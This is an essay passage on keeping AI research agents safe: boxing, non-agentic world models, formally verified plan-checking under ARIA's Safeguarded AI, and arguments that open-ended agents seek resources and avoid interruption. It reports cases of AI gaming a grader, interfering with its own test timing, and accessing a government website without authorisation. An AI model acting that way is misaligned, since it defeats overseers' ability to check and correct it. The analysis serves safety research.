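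In one half-serious scheme, developers train a scientist AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI then translates the scientist AI's output into English, but only if the subject is medicine. The scientist AI would struggle to manipulate anyone directly, and an escape would be easier to notice because Sumerian would start to appear in unexpected places on the internet.

### Taking the agent out

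Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* goes further and proposes a world model that people can read, with no agent attached. Its users would search it for ways to enhance adult intelligence, upload minds, understand neural networks or solve alignment directly. In the crystal example, the chemists would combine the model's concepts of particular elements and structures, run the model to see whether the resulting material superconducts, and decide for themselves what to try next.

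Commenters raised three main objections. One was that a good world model needs an agent behind it, because there is no limit to what could be learned and a learner has to want something to choose what to study. For example, someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could discover more about them than anyone has ever known. Ruthenis answered that developers could choose data about the phenomenon of interest, and that the wants could come from the user. This answer seems adequate for superconductors, because chemists already know what to ask about them.

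Another commenter observed that an accurate model of the world contains models of agents, some of which might try to influence the people running it. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, since a model of physics and biology is enough for many uses. The commenter replied that people choose which observations to record, so their influence remains in the data. The last objection is that someone could turn a powerful world model into an agent, as happened with language models. Ruthenis would share the dangerous details only with trusted people, but that is a weak safeguard for a technique many companies would want.

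*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, another non-agentic system. It would only estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a given compound superconducts, and could not choose an output for any other purpose. It would also distinguish between a statement being true and someone having made it, which is useful in a field where a published claim of superconductivity may be wrong.

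### Checking plans against a specification

Another way to constrain an agent is to examine its plans before it carries them out. In the approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, which Bagiński and Bullock summarise, a mathematical world model describes what the AI's actions would do, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification. For the crystal, one requirement might be

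P(toxic leak | plan) − P(toxic leak | do nothing) ≤ 0.00001

The laboratory would run only plans that come with a proof of this. But the proof applies only to the model of the laboratory, so if the model leaves out a reaction between two powders, a plan can pass and still poison someone. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully.

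Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, the British research agency ARIA's £59 million programme to develop this approach. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, is now an adviser. When it began in 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans.

Both aims have changed. ARIA had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon. The programme moved £18 million from that work to its software tools. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded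 AI*, the agency cancelled a planned second phase on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, although existing projects will finish. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Software is a sensible place to start because a verifier can examine the program itself, whereas for a physical system such as a furnace it can examine only a model. In November 2026, UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reported that AI agents had proved several security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks, with people reviewing the key stages. When the agents tried older versions with known flaws, the proofs correctly failed. Nobody has yet shown anything comparable for a chemistry laboratory, which would first require an adequate model of the chemistry.

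### Does research need an open-ended agent?

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argue that none of this is likely to make very ambitious research safe. (Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about GPT-4 and human values.) Their 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, concerns work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. With one addition from Yudkowsky, the argument runs as follows:

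1. Such work takes a great many steps, and very few sequences of steps succeed.
2. Nobody knows the steps in advance, so people can describe the task only by its outcome.
3. The obstacles are varied and unforeseen. A system can't store an answer to each, so it must work out for itself what will lead to the outcome.
4. It must also acquire new facts and skills, and decide for itself which ones it needs.
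5. Training on behaviour doesn't fix exactly which outcome the system pursues, or which constraints it keeps to.
6. A system that can plan towards almost any outcome will see that resources help and that interruption hurts.

So a system that is able to do the research would be dangerous if its goal were even somewhat wrong.

The third premise is well supported. Nobody can list every step for making an undiscovered superconductor, the way a recipe does for a cake. Gillen and Barnett allow that such a system may have constraints, but they doubt that simple ones will hold, since a planner looking for a way to succeed will tend to find the gaps. For example, an agent that may not say anything false can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

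They illustrate the fifth premise with an AI that could cheat by hacking the program that marks its answers. Training punishes cheating, and the AI stops. It may have acquired a rule against cheating or a false belief that cheating doesn't work. The two look the same in training, but an AI that corrects its beliefs as it learns will eventually drop the false belief.

Whether a bounded task gives an agent a reason to gather resources depends on how hard the task is. Suppose each furnace run has an independent chance p of producing the crystal. After n runs,

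P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the 150 runs in the budget give a 78% chance of success. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 70% chance needs only 120 runs, so its operators could switch it off for six of the 30 days and its plan would still be acceptable. If they demanded a 95% chance, it would need 299 runs, which would take about two laboratories. If p is only 0.1%, even a 70% chance requires 1,204 runs, or the work of about eight laboratories. No plan within the budget would then be acceptable, and the agent would have to give up, find a much better method or get more furnaces.

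So a bounded task doesn't automatically lead to open-ended subgoals, but a task that can't be done within its budget creates strong pressure to exceed it. The operators could avoid this by asking for effort instead of an outcome: "Carry out the 150 most promising runs and report the results." They would get the crystal less often, but the agent would have no reason to seek an eighth laboratory.

A deadline helps less than one might expect, because it makes each day's interruption more costly while the work is going on.

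Splitting the research into small jobs answers the third and fourth premises, provided people decide what the next job is. Gillen and Barnett reply that this would make the work little faster than human research, because people would have to understand each problem well enough to direct it. If people do a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

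If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the whole project goes about nine times faster. That much human involvement would rule out the 30-fold speed-up that Gillen and Barnett have in mind for alignment research, however fast the AI was. But a ninefold speed-up might be enough for a laboratory looking for a superconductor. Drexler adds that people can set objectives and monitor progress without holding up the work, although approving each experiment before it runs would still take time.

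Bagiński and Bullock offer AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that a narrow system can remove a major obstacle in biology without endangering anyone. It shows that some large scientific problems are really prediction problems. But people had already chosen the problem and collected many known structures to train AlphaFold on, and they still have to decide what to do with its predictions. Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold for the opposite purpose, noting that critics used to tell him even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less often now.

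General agents have since taken on much longer jobs. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Gillen and Barnett's own list of large scientific tasks includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is surely a task of that size, and no catastrophe followed. This is good evidence that the ability to do hard, novel work isn't enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about the agents' goals, since a proof requires no physical work and a computer can check it.

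Agents with limited tasks have also gone beyond them. o3, for example, interfered with the timing of its own test. In October 2026, The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported a British minister's account of an OpenAI agent in Australia that accessed information on a government website without authorisation. These cases show that a bounded assignment doesn't keep an agent within its permissions, though neither is close to an attempt to gain unlimited resources.

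Yudkowsky has a further objection, which would apply even if every bounded task were safe. He writes that a sponge is safe too, but building one doesn't stop another company from building something lethal six months later. He therefore thinks a safe system must be able to perform a pivotal act that prevents this, and that no system weak enough to be harmless could perform one. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes bounded tasks will protect the world from other people's AI, but it is not a reason to avoid using them to develop the superconductor.

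### Who chooses the tasks

Making a gram of nerve agent is as simple, physical and bounded a goal as making a gram of superconductor. A system that reliably did only what it was asked would serve anyone entitled to make requests, but also anyone who had stolen the password. People would face a new temptation to misuse such a system with every request, whereas the builders of an AI that acted on its own for the good of humanity would face that temptation mainly while deciding what it should value.

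Some of the safety measures make misuse harder to detect. A behaviourist AI might not recognise a weapon, because whether something is a weapon depends on what people would do with it. Dividing work into small services keeps any one system from pursuing a large plan, but it also hides the customer's plan from the services. Someone could order ten harmless-looking steps from ten different services and combine the results. Drexler's own list of risks includes the help such services could give bad actors.

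Developers could train the system to refuse harmful requests, but it would need to understand people and judge their purposes, which simple goals were supposed to make unnecessary. They could instead leave that judgement to people outside the system. A laboratory might require one person to propose a task and another to approve it, and log the proposal and approval in a record that neither person can alter. This would offer little protection if the two agreed to make the nerve agent, or if the laboratory belonged to a government that wanted it.

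ARIA's programme includes research on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable. This works only if somebody controls access to the system. ARIA's original plan for its applications assumed that the most dangerous general-purpose AI might never become openly available, an assumption the agency now considers false. If anyone can download a capable research agent, the person who chooses its tasks may not be accountable to anyone.
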